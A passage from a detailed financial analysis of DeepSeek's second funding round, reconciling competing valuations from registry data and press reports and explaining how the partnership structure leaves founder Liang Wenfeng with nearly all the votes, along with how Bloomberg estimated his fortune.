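Earlier investors had priority quotas in the second round, according to 凤凰网科技, which cites a report in the financial newspaper 科创板日报 quoting people close to the deal. The size of the quotas is not public. A common form of this right lets an investor buy enough new shares to keep its percentage from falling, but Tencent and Monolith bought more than that. Tencent held about 2.8% of DeepSeek after the first round, so it could have kept that percentage by buying 2.8% of the new shares for about 3 billion yuan. It reportedly paid 10 billion. Monolith needed less than 0.9 billion to keep its percentage and paid 7.5 billion. Either the quotas were much larger than the common form allows, or the earlier investors got most of their new shares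 outside them.

Returning investors took about 39% of the vehicle, or some 40 billion yuan. The same amount in a 50 billion yuan round would have left only about a fifth of it for new investors. The larger round let DeepSeek satisfy its existing backers and still take about 64 billion yuan from new ones. JD.com, which put about 3 billion yuan into the first round, is the only potential returning investor missing from the published names.

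EconoTimes described most of the new investors as industrial companies. That is right by number if telecoms and internet companies count as industrial, since the table lists ten new buyers from outside finance and six new financial firms. The amounts they invested are much closer, at about 28 billion yuan from the industrial buyers and 24 billion from the financial ones. CITIC Securities, whose investment arm is among the four largest partners, is also reportedly preparing DeepSeek's stock market listing.

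### The state's 27%

State investors supplied about 27% of the second round, compared with 2% of the first, according to The Information. Their share of the 105.5 billion yuan round comes to about 28.5 billion yuan. According to 智东西's summary of the report, these investors included the national AI fund, which put in 1 billion yuan, and China Mobile, China Telecom, CICC, CITIC Securities and China Life, which put in between 2 and 8 billion yuan each.

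The registry shares support most of this. Based on those shares, China Mobile and CITIC Securities invested 8 billion yuan each and China Telecom invested 3 billion. With the AI fund's 1 billion, the total is 20 billion, or 19% of the round. CICC and China Life could account for the missing 8.5 billion within the reported range, and the unnamed partners' 11% of the vehicle is large enough to include it. It is unclear whether The Information also counted SMIC, which 智东西 calls state-owned but lists among the chip companies, without an amount. A count by investor name would also miss any state money in private investment funds.

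The rise from 2% to 27% is slightly steeper than it would be for outside money alone, because only the first round's total includes Liang's money. Without his money, the AI fund's first-round payment was 3.2% of the total instead of 1.9%, so the state's share of outside money grew about eightfold. Most of the increase came from companies that sell telecoms or financial services, while the national AI fund paid roughly what it had paid before. The second round sold 17.4% of DeepSeek, so the state investors' 27% of the round bought them about 4.7% of the company.

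## Where $86 billion, 608 billion yuan and 615 billion yuan come from

By late November 2026, three valuations of DeepSeek were in circulation: $86 billion, 608 billion yuan and 615.5 billion yuan. At the exchange rate news outlets were using, $86 billion was only about 574 billion yuan, less than either yuan figure. Most of the gap comes from the amount raised, which Bloomberg rounded to 100 billion yuan and other publishers gave as 105.5 billion. The fraction of the company that investors received is the only input that does not depend on anonymous sources.

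### The fraction sold

Most Chinese media took the registry data from commercial databases, but IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地* (2026), from a Chinese technology site, used the government's own company information system. It gives DeepSeek's registered capital as 16.447496 million yuan before the second round and 19.918707 million after it. The fraction sold is the increase divided by the new total:

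**3.471211 million yuan ÷ 19.918707 million yuan = 17.43%**

The 21.1% that 每日经济新闻 and others printed is the growth over the old total, not the fraction sold.

Liang's stake is consistent with these figures. Existing owners keep 82.57% of the company, and 82.57% of Liang's earlier 81.65% stake is 67.42%, which is what IT之家 reports he holds after the round. The new shares therefore explain the whole drop, and there is no sign that he bought or sold any himself.

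### How $86 billion follows from 100 billion yuan

Bloomberg based its $86 billion on the roughly 100 billion yuan ($15 billion) raised, according to Faisal, who retells the story. The registry supplies the other input:

**100 billion yuan ÷ 17.43% = 574 billion yuan**

**574 billion yuan ÷ 6.67 yuan per dollar = $86 billion**

This is a reconstruction, because Faisal does not show the division. But the obvious alternatives give different answers. Dividing by the 21.1% growth gives $71 billion, and adding 100 billion yuan to a pre-money valuation of 500 billion yuan gives $90 billion.

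The same story values two small personal stakes, and these support the reconstruction. Robin Zeng, the founder of the battery maker CATL, holds 0.18% of DeepSeek, which Faisal reports as worth $154.6 million. That implies a valuation of $85.9 billion for the whole company. Since 0.18% could be rounded from anything between 0.175% and 0.185%, the valuation could be from about $84 billion to $88 billion. At $92 billion, even a 0.175% stake would be worth $161 million, so the reported value of Zeng's shares must be based on a company valuation closer to $86 billion.

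The 100 billion yuan figure is the weak point in the calculation. It is a fair rounding of 105.5 billion, but dividing it by a fraction known to four digits makes the valuation look more precise than it is. Each extra billion yuan raised adds about 5.7 billion to the implied valuation, so leaving out 5.5 billion lowers the result by about 32 billion yuan, or nearly $5 billion.

Other reports of the price also suggest that 100 billion is too low. Subtracting it from 574 billion leaves a pre-money valuation of 474 billion yuan, which is below the 480 billion minimum DeepSeek was seeking in July, according to the Bloomberg story carried by Fortune (2026). In October, Bloomberg and Caijing both reported a figure of 500 billion, as relayed respectively in 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026) and 凤凰网's *消息称DeepSeek二轮融资增至1000亿元，投前估值约5000亿元* (2026). None of these reports mentions a price cut.

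With 105.5 billion yuan in place of 100 billion, the same division gives 605.4 billion yuan, or about $91 billion.

Outlets described the $86 billion figure less carefully as they repeated it. Faisal kept the word "implied". Hindustan Times' *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s wealth hits $55 billion after fresh funding* (2026) attributed the figure to "estimates". Kommersant, citing The Straits Times, reported that DeepSeek's value had reached $86 billion. Readers can't tell from Kommersant's version that an outsider calculated the figure by division and that DeepSeek never announced it.

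### A check from the investors' payments

The division that Reuters applied to Korrun's filing in July also works for the second round, and it does not use the total raised. The best candidate is Tencent, which reportedly paid 10 billion yuan. Its 9.5653% of the investment vehicle, which holds about 17.27% of DeepSeek, is a look-through stake of 1.6515%:

**10 billion yuan ÷ 1.6515% = 605.5 billion yuan**

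This matches the 605.4 billion from the corrected division, but it is weaker evidence than Korrun's filing because 第一财经 attributes Tencent's 10 billion to market talk. The registry percentages still show what each investor must have paid for a given valuation to be right.

| Investor | Payment if DeepSeek is worth 574 billion yuan | If 605.5 billion | If 615.5 billion | Reported payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
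| Tencent | 9.48 | 10.00 | 10.16 | about 10 |
| China Mobile | 7.58 | 8.00 | 8.13 | between 2 and 8 |
| Monolith | 7.11 | 7.50 | 7.62 | 7.5 |

(Payments are in billions of yuan.)

Only the 608 billion yuan valuation produces round sums. The $86 billion valuation would be right only if Tencent had paid about half a billion yuan less than reported.

### The extra 10 billion in 615.5 billion

金融界's *曝DeepSeek第二轮融资1055亿元* (2026) attributes both the 105.5 billion yuan raised and the 615.5 billion yuan valuation to The Information. In November, 第一财经 repeated both figures, citing media reports, and described the valuation as post-money. IT之家 cited the same valuation from 证券时报, a financial newspaper, which attributed it to people with knowledge of the deal and put the amount raised at 100 to 105.5 billion yuan.

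Subtracting the new cash shows how somebody probably made the figure:

**615.5 billion yuan − 105.5 billion yuan = 510 billion yuan**

The 615.5 billion yuan figure looks like a pre-money valuation of 510 billion plus 105.5 billion in cash. Dividing by the registry fraction would be unlikely to produce a figure that leaves such a round number once the cash is subtracted. The 615.5 billion was also in print three weeks before the new registry entry became public, so a reporter could not have calculated it from that entry.

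Bloomberg and Caijing, however, reported a pre-money valuation of 500 billion yuan, which is hard to distinguish from 510 billion in dollars. Radar Digital's *DeepSeek reportedly raised US$ 15 billion with Tencent and CATL* (2026) converted the 500 billion to about $75 billion on 22 October. At the same rate, 510 billion yuan is $76.5 billion, which a reporter could reasonably call "about $75 billion".

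According to the registry, registered capital grew by 21.10%, which matches an investment of 105.5 billion yuan at a pre-money valuation of 500 billion. At a valuation of 510 billion, it would have grown by only 20.69%.

The same mismatch appears in the fraction sold. Dividing 105.5 by 615.5 gives 17.14%, but the fraction in the registry is 17.43%. That gap of less than a third of a percentage point corresponds to about 10 billion yuan of valuation. For a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan to match the registry fraction, DeepSeek would have had to raise 107.3 billion yuan, about 1.8 billion more than the highest exact figure in the reports.

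None of these reports explains the gap, so what follows is conjecture. The Information's sources may have counted shares that DeepSeek has promised to employees but not yet issued. Investors often count them when negotiating a price, because those shares will dilute their stakes later. The registry leaves them out. If the sources did count them, DeepSeek's existing shares could be worth 500 billion yuan and the promised ones 10 billion, and both reported pre-money valuations would be correct.

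虎嗅网's account of the first round gives this some support. It describes a new employee option pool equal to 5% of the company, worth about 17.5 billion yuan at the first round's price, which DeepSeek added to the pre-money valuation. But at the second round's share price, that pool would be worth about 25 billion yuan. The explanation works only if existing partnerships already hold the shares for more than half of the pool, or if the second round's calculation used a different, smaller set of options.

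The 615.5 billion figure may instead be a mistake, since 500 billion plus 105.5 billion is 605.5 billion, which differs by one digit. Several outlets printed the higher number, but most were repeating The Information, so their agreement is weak evidence. 证券时报 is the exception, if its sources gave the valuation independently. That makes the option pool a slightly more likely explanation than a mistake.

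The evidence fits badly with a third idea, that late investors paid more per share than early ones. Tencent, an early and reportedly willing buyer, and Monolith, another returning investor, paid the same price per share if the reported amounts are right. China Mobile, a new investor, also fits that price if it invested 8 billion yuan.

### Where 608 billion may come from

The 608 billion yuan figure has the weakest sourcing. *AI丨DeepSeek最新估值或達6078億元人民幣*, a report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞, gives it more exactly as 607.8 billion yuan, post-money, with 105.5 billion raised. The report cites mainland Chinese media without naming them, so it is unclear who published the number first. Unlike the 615.5 billion figure, the 608 billion figure appeared with news of the registry change, so someone may have derived it from the registry.

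An obvious guess is that this person started from 106 billion yuan, the rounded size of the round that some Chinese media used:

**106 billion yuan ÷ 17.43% = 608.3 billion yuan**

That rounds to 608 billion, but 信報財經新聞 printed 607.8 billion and 105.5 billion yuan, and the division does not produce that pair. Dividing 105.5 billion by 17.43% does not give 607.8 billion either; it gives 605.4 billion. Subtracting the 105.5 billion in cash from 607.8 billion leaves 502.3 billion, which would be an odd price to negotiate.

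A currency conversion fits better. At 6.679 yuan to the dollar, almost exactly the rate Chinese sites were using in late October, $91 billion is 607.8 billion yuan. The $91 billion could itself have begun as 605.5 billion yuan, which someone converted to $90.8 billion and rounded up to $91 billion before a Chinese outlet converted it back into yuan. Those steps add a little over 2 billion yuan. This too is conjecture, and none of these reports contains the intermediate dollar figure it requires. If this is right, though, the 608 billion figure adds no information about DeepSeek to the 605.5 billion figure.

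### Yuan into dollars

The yuan rose slightly against the dollar between the two rounds, which changed the dollar valuations even when the yuan price stayed the same. On 5 August, Zhang's *China’s DeepSeek Restarts Paused Second Fundraiser at Pre-Money Valuation of USD74.1 Billion* (2026) converted the pre-money valuation of 500 billion yuan to $74.1 billion, at about 6.75 yuan to the dollar. By 24 September, 金融界's *DeepSeek年化营收突破10亿美元，计划10月底前完成第二轮融资* (2026) gave the same valuation as $75 billion, an increase of $0.9 billion due solely to the exchange rate.

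Later conversions use nearly the same rate. The 金融界 report of 30 October converted $15 billion to 100.153 billion yuan, a rate of 6.677 yuan to the dollar. TMTPost gave 105.5 billion yuan as $15.8 billion on the same day, also about 6.68. Faisal's November figures for the two rounds together, 150 billion yuan and $22.5 billion, give 6.67. These are newsroom conversions, not the official reference rate that China's central bank sets each trading day, so the last digit of any dollar figure here deserves little weight.

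That digit does not affect the comparison between the valuations. At 6.67 yuan to the dollar, 607.8 billion yuan is $91.1 billion and 615.5 billion is $92.3 billion. For 615.5 billion yuan to equal $86 billion, the exchange rate would have to be 7.16 yuan to the dollar, about 7% higher than in any of the autumn conversions.

At the current exchange rate, $86 billion is about 30 to 40 billion yuan less than the other two valuations, 608 billion and 615.5 billion yuan. An outdated rate can hide this gap. TechNode was still converting at about 7.1 yuan to the dollar in June, and at that rate $86 billion becomes 611 billion yuan, which falls between the other two and makes all three appear to agree.

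AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026) gives the first-round valuation in its headline in Singapore dollars. Comparing that figure directly with November's $86 billion, which is in US dollars, would make it seem that DeepSeek's valuation had risen by only 28%.

### How much the share price rose

Faisal reports that DeepSeek's valuation climbed by more than 70% in about five months. The increase from $50 billion to $86 billion is 72%, but $15 billion of it is cash from the new investors. Without that cash, the valuation rose 42%, to $71 billion. The 42% increase is how much more investors were willing to pay for each share.

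Both dollar figures are rounded down or too low. The June valuation was closer to $52 billion, as Caixin reported, and the November one should be about $91 billion if the round raised 105.5 billion yuan. The two errors almost cancel out.

| Comparison | June, post-money | November, post-money | Headline rise | November, pre-money | Rise in share price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg's rounded dollars | $50 billion | $86 billion | 72% | $71 billion | 42% |
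| June figure corrected, November left as it is | $52 billion | $86 billion | 65% | $71 billion | 37% |
| Yuan, with 105.5 billion raised | 351 billion yuan | 605.5 billion yuan | 73% | 500 billion yuan | 42% |

The yuan row is the most reliable. The second row corrects only the June figure, which puts it further from the yuan result than Bloomberg was. The share price rose slightly more in dollars, by about 45%, because the yuan strengthened after July.

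In the autumn, 凤凰网 and the 金融界 report of 24 September still used the June valuation of nearly 400 billion yuan, from which the rise would be only 25%. That figure may come from treating 350 billion yuan as the value before the first round added 51 billion, as 虎嗅网 does, but the July stock exchange filings contradict it.

DeepSeek's valuation rose by about 255 billion yuan between the rounds. About 105.5 billion of that was new cash. The other 149 billion came from a rise in the price of existing shares, assuming they are worth as much as the investors' shares.

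The two rounds together raised about 156.5 billion yuan, according to 第一财经, or roughly a quarter of the 605.5 billion yuan valuation. DeepSeek will already have spent some of that money, but the valuation includes the rest, so its models, staff and future business are valued at that much less than the headline figure.

The table sets out each figure with its origin. Dollar amounts marked "converted" use 6.67 yuan to the dollar.

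| Figure | Source | Inputs | Basis | Exchange rate, yuan per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $86 billion (574 billion yuan) | Bloomberg, as retold by Faisal | About 100 billion yuan raised; 17.43% sold | Post-money; reported as implied, division reconstructed | About 6.67 |
| 607.8 billion yuan ($91 billion, converted) | Unnamed mainland media, cited by 信報財經新聞 | 105.5 billion yuan raised; other input unknown | Post-money; reported | Perhaps 6.68, if it began as $91 billion (conjecture) |
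| 615.5 billion yuan ($92 billion, converted) | The Information; also 证券时报 | 105.5 billion yuan raised, probably added to 510 billion | Post-money; reported, addition inferred | None needed |
| 605.5 billion yuan ($91 billion, converted) | Calculation | Tencent's reported 10 billion yuan; its 1.6515% look-through stake | Post-money; calculated | None needed |
| 500 billion yuan ($75 billion) | Bloomberg and Caijing | Unnamed people close to the deal | Pre-money; reported | About 6.67 |
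| 510 billion yuan ($76 billion, converted) | Calculation | 615.5 billion minus 105.5 billion yuan | Pre-money; calculated | None needed |
| 351 billion yuan ($52 billion), June | Korrun's filing, with Reuters' division | 2.9 billion yuan paid for 0.8265% | Post-money; calculated from a filing | 6.77 |

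## What the investors own and who controls DeepSeek

Outside investors paid about 136.5 billion yuan in the two rounds, but only one of them, the national AI fund, owns DeepSeek shares directly. The others own parts of two partnerships that own shares. Liang controls the company that manages both partnerships, so he votes the partnerships' shares as well as his own.

### From the investor to the share

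The registry change of 17 November left DeepSeek with five direct shareholders, according to 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释* (2026).

| Direct shareholder | Share of DeepSeek | Whose money | Who votes the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en | 49.7020% | Mostly Liang's | Liang |
| Liang Wenfeng | 25.6041% | Liang's | Liang |
| Hangzhou Chengyan | 17.2650% | Second-round investors' | Liang, through Hangzhou Chengce |
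| Hangzhou Chengli | 7.0364% | First-round investors' | Liang, through Hangzhou Chengce |
| National AI fund | 0.3925% | The state's | The fund |

The entry also confirms that the national AI fund bought the small part of the new capital that Hangzhou Chengyan did not take.

Hangzhou Chengce, a consulting company 99% owned by Liang, is the general partner of both investment vehicles. Its contribution to the second, Hangzhou Chengyan, is about 5,000 yuan, which was 83.33% of the partnership when registered contributions totaled only 6,000 yuan. Chengce's share fell to 0.0001% when 31 new partners joined and Liang left, according to 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026). The new contributions brought the total to 3.439 billion yuan. Chengce remained the general partner, so it controls the votes on shares for which investors paid about 104.5 billion yuan.

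智东西 also names the partners missing from 第一财经's list of second-round buyers. A fund linked to China Life has 4.78% of the vehicle, two CICC investors together have 1.91%, and a fund linked to SMIC has 1.60%. At the price the others paid, these stakes would have cost about 5 billion, 2 billion and 1.7 billion yuan. Together with the stakes of the state investors already identified, they total about 28.7 billion yuan, or 27% of the round, which matches The Information's figure.

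Many investors are one or two layers further from DeepSeek. 科创板日报's *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (2026) reports that some industrial companies could invest only through an investment firm's fund, which then joined the vehicle. Monolith's second-round fund has 13 listed companies among its backers, including the video site Bilibili and the drinks chain Mixue. One practical reason for these layers is that, by law, a limited partnership can normally have no more than 50 partners.

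### What a limited partner gets

Under China's Partnership Enterprise Law, the general partner of a limited partnership manages it and is liable for all its debts. Limited partners can lose no more than they committed to pay in, but Article 68 bars them from running the partnership or representing it to outsiders. Voting the vehicle's shares at a DeepSeek shareholders' meeting means representing the vehicle, so Chengce, as general partner, casts the votes.

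Under Article 68, limited partners may still give advice on the business, obtain the partnership's audited accounts, and inspect its books when their own interests are at stake. They may also sue on the partnership's behalf if the general partner neglects to enforce its rights. But these rights cover only the partnership, whose accounts would show one large holding of DeepSeek shares and need not reveal much about DeepSeek's revenue or spending.

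Replacing the general partner would be hard. The law lets partners expel a partner for serious misconduct, but only if all the other partners agree, and Hangzhou Chengyan has 31 besides the general partner. The partnership agreement, which is not public, could add grounds for expulsion.

The agreement also sets how the partners divide profits. Managers of private investment funds commonly keep about a fifth of the gains, and if Chengce did the same, the investors would receive less than their registered shares indicate. DoNews' *DeepSeek融资500亿* reports that first-round investors share returns in proportion to what they invested, which suggests that Chengce takes no such cut. No similar report covers the second round.

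### Tencent's 4% and other look-through stakes

Tencent's share of the second vehicle gives it 1.65% of DeepSeek. Its share of the first appears only as "over 33%" in 科创板日报's July report, but its reported payment was a third of the vehicle's money:

**one third × 7.0364% = 2.35%**

Together the two holdings give Tencent about 4.0% of DeepSeek. This figure uses the first vehicle's current share of the company, which was 8.52% before the second round diluted it. At a valuation of 605.5 billion yuan, Tencent's stake would be worth about 24 billion yuan, compared with the 20 billion it reportedly paid.

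The same method gives the other large holdings.

| Investor | Through the first vehicle | Through the second vehicle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 2.35% | 1.65% | 4.0% |
| CATL and affiliated funds | 1.2% | 1.65% | 2.8% |
| Monolith | 0.7% | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| China Mobile | none | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| CITIC Securities | none | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| IDG Capital | 0.7% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| NetEase | 0.7% | 0.4% | 1.1% |

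Most of the money that investment firms put into DeepSeek belongs to their own backers. Korrun, a luggage maker, is one of Monolith's backers, and Reuters reported that its indirect stake in DeepSeek was 0.0114% in July. The second round has since reduced that to about 0.0094%. Korrun will probably receive less than that share of any payout, because funds normally deduct fees before paying their backers. 科创板日报 reported that some prospective investors decided to wait rather than join the second round after including taxes and fees in their forecasts.

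### Liang's 99.6% of the votes

In August, DeepSeek agreed to buy shares in the stock market listing of Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, whose filing had to describe its new investors. The filing cites a statement from DeepSeek that Liang held 31.0078% directly and controlled another 68.7129% through Ningbo Cheng'en and Hangzhou Chengli, a total of 99.7207%, according to 金融界's *宇树科技IPO定价出炉，梁文锋旗下DeepSeek获战略配售* (2026). The same sum for the November holdings is 99.6075%. In the second round, Liang's economic stake fell by about 14 percentage points, to 67.4%, while his share of the votes fell by about a tenth of a point.

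虎嗅网's *DeepSeek完成超500亿元融资 资本无投票权且锁定五年* (2026) reported that Liang held 100% of the votes and an 84.29% economic stake after the first round. The voting figure leaves out the national AI fund. The 84.29% figure appears to be out of date, since it matches his stake before he bought new shares in April.

Liang would control DeepSeek today even without the vehicles. China's Company Law requires two-thirds of the votes for the most important decisions, such as changing a company's articles or issuing new capital. Liang's own shares and Ningbo Cheng'en's come to 75.3%, so he could pass such decisions even if every outside investor voted against him. But if the investors had votes, a third round that sold about 11.5% of the company would take him below two-thirds. The vehicles let him sell far more than that and still decide alone.

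His control matters to investors because their aims may differ from his. At an online meeting before the first round closed, Liang told them that DeepSeek is interested only in what makes its models more intelligent, according to a source quoted in Jiang and Chen's *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng’s grip*. An investor who would prefer higher prices or more advertising can't outvote him.

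Unlike the other investors, the national AI fund invested directly in the first round, kept its votes and avoided the lock-up, according to a report in The Information that Reuters relayed. Bloomberg's sources also said that the fund had votes and that Tencent and JD.com had none, according to a summary in Techmeme's *Sources*. With 0.39% of the votes, the fund cannot block anything, but as a direct shareholder it can ask to see DeepSeek's own accounts, which may be worth more to it than the votes. Tencent has about ten times the fund's economic stake but no such right by law, though DeepSeek may have granted it one by contract.

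### The known and unknown terms

Investors in young companies usually negotiate rights that affect what their shares are worth. If the company is sold or closes, a liquidation preference lets them take back their money before the founder receives anything. A redemption right lets them demand their money back, often if the company has not listed by an agreed date. In China, the founder often personally promises to buy the shares back. The table shows which terms have been reported for DeepSeek's two rounds. It leaves out the national AI fund, whose shares carry different rights.

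| Term | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Votes in DeepSeek | None | None |
| Lock-up | Five years | Unknown |
| Board seats | None | Unknown |
| Information | Unknown | Little before investing; later rights unknown |
| Priority in the next round | Yes, according to people close to the deal | Unknown |
| Liquidation preference | Unknown | Unknown |
| Redemption right | Unknown | Unknown |
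| Protection if a later round is cheaper | Unknown | Unknown |

The evidence is strongest that investors have no votes, because the registry shows the partnership structure in both rounds and 郑 reports that second-round investors again have no votes. The claim of a five-year lock-up in the first round comes from The Information's sources. Reports on the second round do not mention a lock-up, though it would be natural for that round to repeat it. DoNews and 虎嗅网 report that first-round investors got no board seats. 虎嗅网 adds that DeepSeek had not officially confirmed any of the terms.

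Jiuan Medical, also known as Andon Health, invested indirectly in the first round through Shixiang's fund, and one of its filings comes close to answering the question about redemption. Andon Health's *Announcement on Abnormal Stock Trading Fluctuations* (2026) warns that the company's "innovation investments" have no guarantee of principal or of a minimum return. This is evidence against a simple promise of repayment, but the warning covers all of the company's innovation investments. It also doesn't rule out a liquidation preference, which is not a guarantee because it pays nothing if there is nothing left to distribute.

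The negotiations for the second round also suggest that investors got few protections. Some asked for better terms through their fund managers and learned there was "no room" to negotiate, a person familiar with the deal told 科创板日报. DeepSeek vetted the investors and turned down one that several funds wanted to bring in. A state investor stayed out because its rules barred it from joining the partnership structure. Investors with so little bargaining power probably did not win unusual guarantees, although DeepSeek could have offered everyone standard ones to make up for their lack of votes.

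Any preference would also have to come from outside the vehicle, because nearly all the money inside Hangzhou Chengyan belongs to investors, and protecting one of them would take money from another. DeepSeek or Liang would have to promise it to the vehicle. Liang's own company would then be responsible for enforcing that promise, so the limited partners' right to sue on the vehicle's behalf would matter a good deal.

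### How protections can inflate a valuation

If the investors' shares carry protections that Liang's lack, valuing his shares at the same price overstates what his are worth. The invented company from the first section shows how large the effect can be. An investor pays 20 for 20% of it, so the post-money valuation is 100. This time the investor's shares carry a liquidation preference of 20. Suppose the company is equally likely to sell later for 150 or for 10, ignoring interest.

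| | Company sells for | Investor receives | Founder receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outcome | 150 | 30 | 120 |
| Bad outcome | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Average | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| According to the post-money valuation | 100 | 20 | 80 |

In the good outcome, the investor does better by taking 20% of the price than by claiming the 20. In the bad outcome, the investor takes everything under the preference. The investor receives 20 on average and has paid a fair price, but the company is worth 80, not 100, and the founder's shares are worth 60, not 80. Without the preference, the investor would receive only 16 on average.

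Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev measured this effect in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020). They studied 135 American unicorns, private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion, and took the terms of each share class from the companies' legal filings. Their model simulates what a company might be worth when it lists, sells itself or fails, and calculates what each class would receive in each case. They then found the company value at which the newest shares were worth what investors had paid, and added up the value of all the classes.

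The reported valuations were on average 48% above the model's values. Ordinary shares, the kind that founders and employees usually hold, were overvalued by 56%. For 65 of the 135 companies, the corrected value was below $1 billion. The largest gaps came from strong protections, such as a guaranteed return if the company lists on the stock market. The payments company Square gave this guarantee to investors who bought its shares at $15.46 in 2014, in a round that valued it at $6 billion. Its value under the model was about $2.2 billion. Square listed a year later at $9 a share and had to give those investors extra shares.

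There are reasonable objections to these numbers. They depend on assumptions about how much a company's value will swing and how long investors will wait for their money, and protections are worth more when the swings are larger. The model also takes the price paid by the newest investors as fair, so it corrects for differences between shares but not for any excess optimism among those investors. Most preferences disappear when a company lists successfully, because the protected shares then become ordinary ones, so the correction should be small for a company that is very likely to succeed.

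If the study's average applied to DeepSeek, a valuation of 605.5 billion yuan would fall to about 409 billion. That correction is probably too large, because the American investors in the sample typically had preferences, and many had stronger rights, while no report mentions any such rights for DeepSeek's investors. But outsiders cannot rule out a liquidation preference or a promise by Liang to buy back shares, and either would change this conclusion.

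### How restrictions can have the opposite effect

The known terms mostly make the investors' shares less attractive than Liang's. A discount for missing votes would make the first-round valuation too low, although The Next Web treated the terms as a reason for caution about that valuation, which it described as "priced by investors who accepted no governance rights". If the restrictions made the investors' shares worth a hypothetical 20% less than Liang's, and 605.5 billion yuan were the valuation at the investors' price, the whole company would be worth about 720 billion yuan.

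The first round is a partial test, because the national AI fund bought shares without these restrictions. Its reported payment works out to the same price per share as the vehicle's investors paid, although their shares have no votes and a five-year lock-up. In the second round, the fund's reported 1 billion yuan works out to about 2% more per share than the vehicle's investors paid, a difference that rounding could explain.

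Votes and the freedom to sell may still have value. DeepSeek had political reasons to welcome a state fund and may have given it the better shares at no extra charge. The fund also has too few votes to decide anything. Liang has enough to decide everything, and a buyer who wanted that control might pay well above 605.5 billion yuan for the company.

Liang may be unable to sell his shares for nearly as long as the first-round investors, who have to wait until about the middle of 2031. If DeepSeek lists in 2027, as 第一财经 says it is reportedly planning to, the STAR Market's rules would normally stop Liang, as the controlling shareholder, from selling for three years, until 2030. The investors' lock-up is therefore a poor reason to value his shares above theirs, and almost the only argument for doing so is that he controls the company.

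## How Liang's fortune was put at $55 billion

The $55 billion figure is an estimate by the Bloomberg Billionaires Index from late November 2026. Kommersant took the figure from The Straits Times, which carries Bloomberg stories, and Hindustan Times ran it the same day. DeepSeek did not respond to requests for comment on the figures, according to Faisal.

Most of Bloomberg's estimate comes from multiplying Liang's stake in DeepSeek by the company's valuation. He owned 67.42% after the second round, which at a valuation of $86 billion was worth $58 billion, or $3 billion more than the fortune Bloomberg published. The July estimate has the same gap. Bloomberg put his stake then at about 78% of a $50 billion company, or $39 billion, but his fortune at $36 billion. The gap is small compared with the doubts about the valuation itself, but it is the best clue to what else Bloomberg adds and subtracts.

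### Liang's stake from 84% to 67%

No report describes Liang selling any DeepSeek shares, but his percentage has changed three times since February 2025, when Bloomberg put it at 84%.

| Date | What happened | Liang's stake |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Liang held 1% directly and the rest through Ningbo Cheng'en | 84.29% |
| April 2026 | He bought new shares, which raised his direct stake to 34% | 89.5% (calculated) |
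| First round | Outsiders received 8.8% of the company | 81.65% |
| Second round | Outsiders received another 17.43% | 67.42% |

The April figure follows from the others. To have 84.29% in total with only 1% in his own name, Liang must have owned about 84.1% of Ningbo Cheng'en, the partnership that then held the other 99%. After April the partnership held 66%:

**34% + (84.1% × 66%) = 89.5%**

Taking 8.8% off that leaves 81.65%, the stake 凤凰网's *暴涨3850%，梁文锋财富增速全球第一，新富豪们都在拼技术* (2026) quotes from the database Qichacha. Dilution in the second round then accounts for the drop to 67.42%.

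Bloomberg's 78% does not fit this sequence. The Business Times' *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng becomes the world's richest AI model creator* (2026) calls it an estimate, and Bloomberg may have made it without the new registry entry. One calculation that works is to start from the old stake, dilute it by the whole $7.4 billion raised, and credit Liang with new shares for his own $3 billion:

**84.29% × (1 − 7.4 ÷ 50) + 3 ÷ 50 = 77.8%**

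The registry shows that outsiders got a smaller stake in the company than this guess implied, and that Liang received no new shares in July. The guess would have been reasonable at the time.

### How Bloomberg values a company without a share price

Morin, a consultant at the Helen Brown Group, which researches potential donors for charities, compared Bloomberg's method with Forbes's. For a listed company, Bloomberg multiplies the owner's shares by the latest closing price. For an unlisted one, it usually calculates the ratio of value to yearly earnings at similar listed companies and applies that ratio to the unlisted company's earnings. It then takes 5% off the value of most unlisted companies because an owner cannot sell their shares quickly at a fair price. It takes off more if the assets are concentrated in a country with a weak credit rating.

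DeepSeek has not published its earnings, so outsiders cannot value the company as a multiple of them. Bloomberg instead used the price of the funding round, which is more direct evidence but does not show whether the 5% discount still applies.

Bloomberg can also set a discount for one company. IBTimes UK's *TikTok Billionaire Zhang Yiming's Net Worth Soars Past Mukesh Ambani's* reports that Bloomberg took 25% off the value of ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, from March 2024, when the US House of Representatives passed a bill threatening to ban the app. Bloomberg cut that discount to 10% in June 2026, after ByteDance had sold TikTok's US operations. DeepSeek also faces political risks, including American export controls on chips, but Bloomberg evidently did not apply a discount for them, since one of 25% would have put Liang's stake at about $43 billion in November.

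Cash and debts are harder to see than shares. According to Morin, Bloomberg counts dividends and the proceeds of share sales after tax, leaves out holdings it cannot verify, and makes no assumptions about personal debt. Forbes subtracts the debts it knows of. Bloomberg also rates its confidence in each estimate from one star to five, and gives one star to fortunes that, like Liang's, consist mainly of unlisted holdings and require several assumptions to value.

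### The missing $3 billion

The two obvious explanations for the gap are a percentage discount and a deduction for the $3 billion that Liang put into DeepSeek in June. For November, they produce nearly the same figure, because 5% of $58 billion is $2.9 billion. The difference between them is clearer in earlier estimates.

Faisal reports that the second round raised Liang's fortune by 45%, so it must have been about $37.9 billion just before. That is close to the "roughly $38 billion" that The Economist printed in July. The rise from $36 billion makes sense if Bloomberg replaced its estimated 78% stake with the 81.65% in the registry and kept the $50 billion valuation.

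| | July | Just before the November revision | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang's stake | 78% | 81.65% | 67.42% |
| DeepSeek's valuation | $50 billion | $50 billion (assumed) | $86 billion |
| Value of the stake | $39.0 billion | $40.8 billion | $58.0 billion |
| With a 10% discount | $35.1 billion | $36.7 billion | $52.2 billion |
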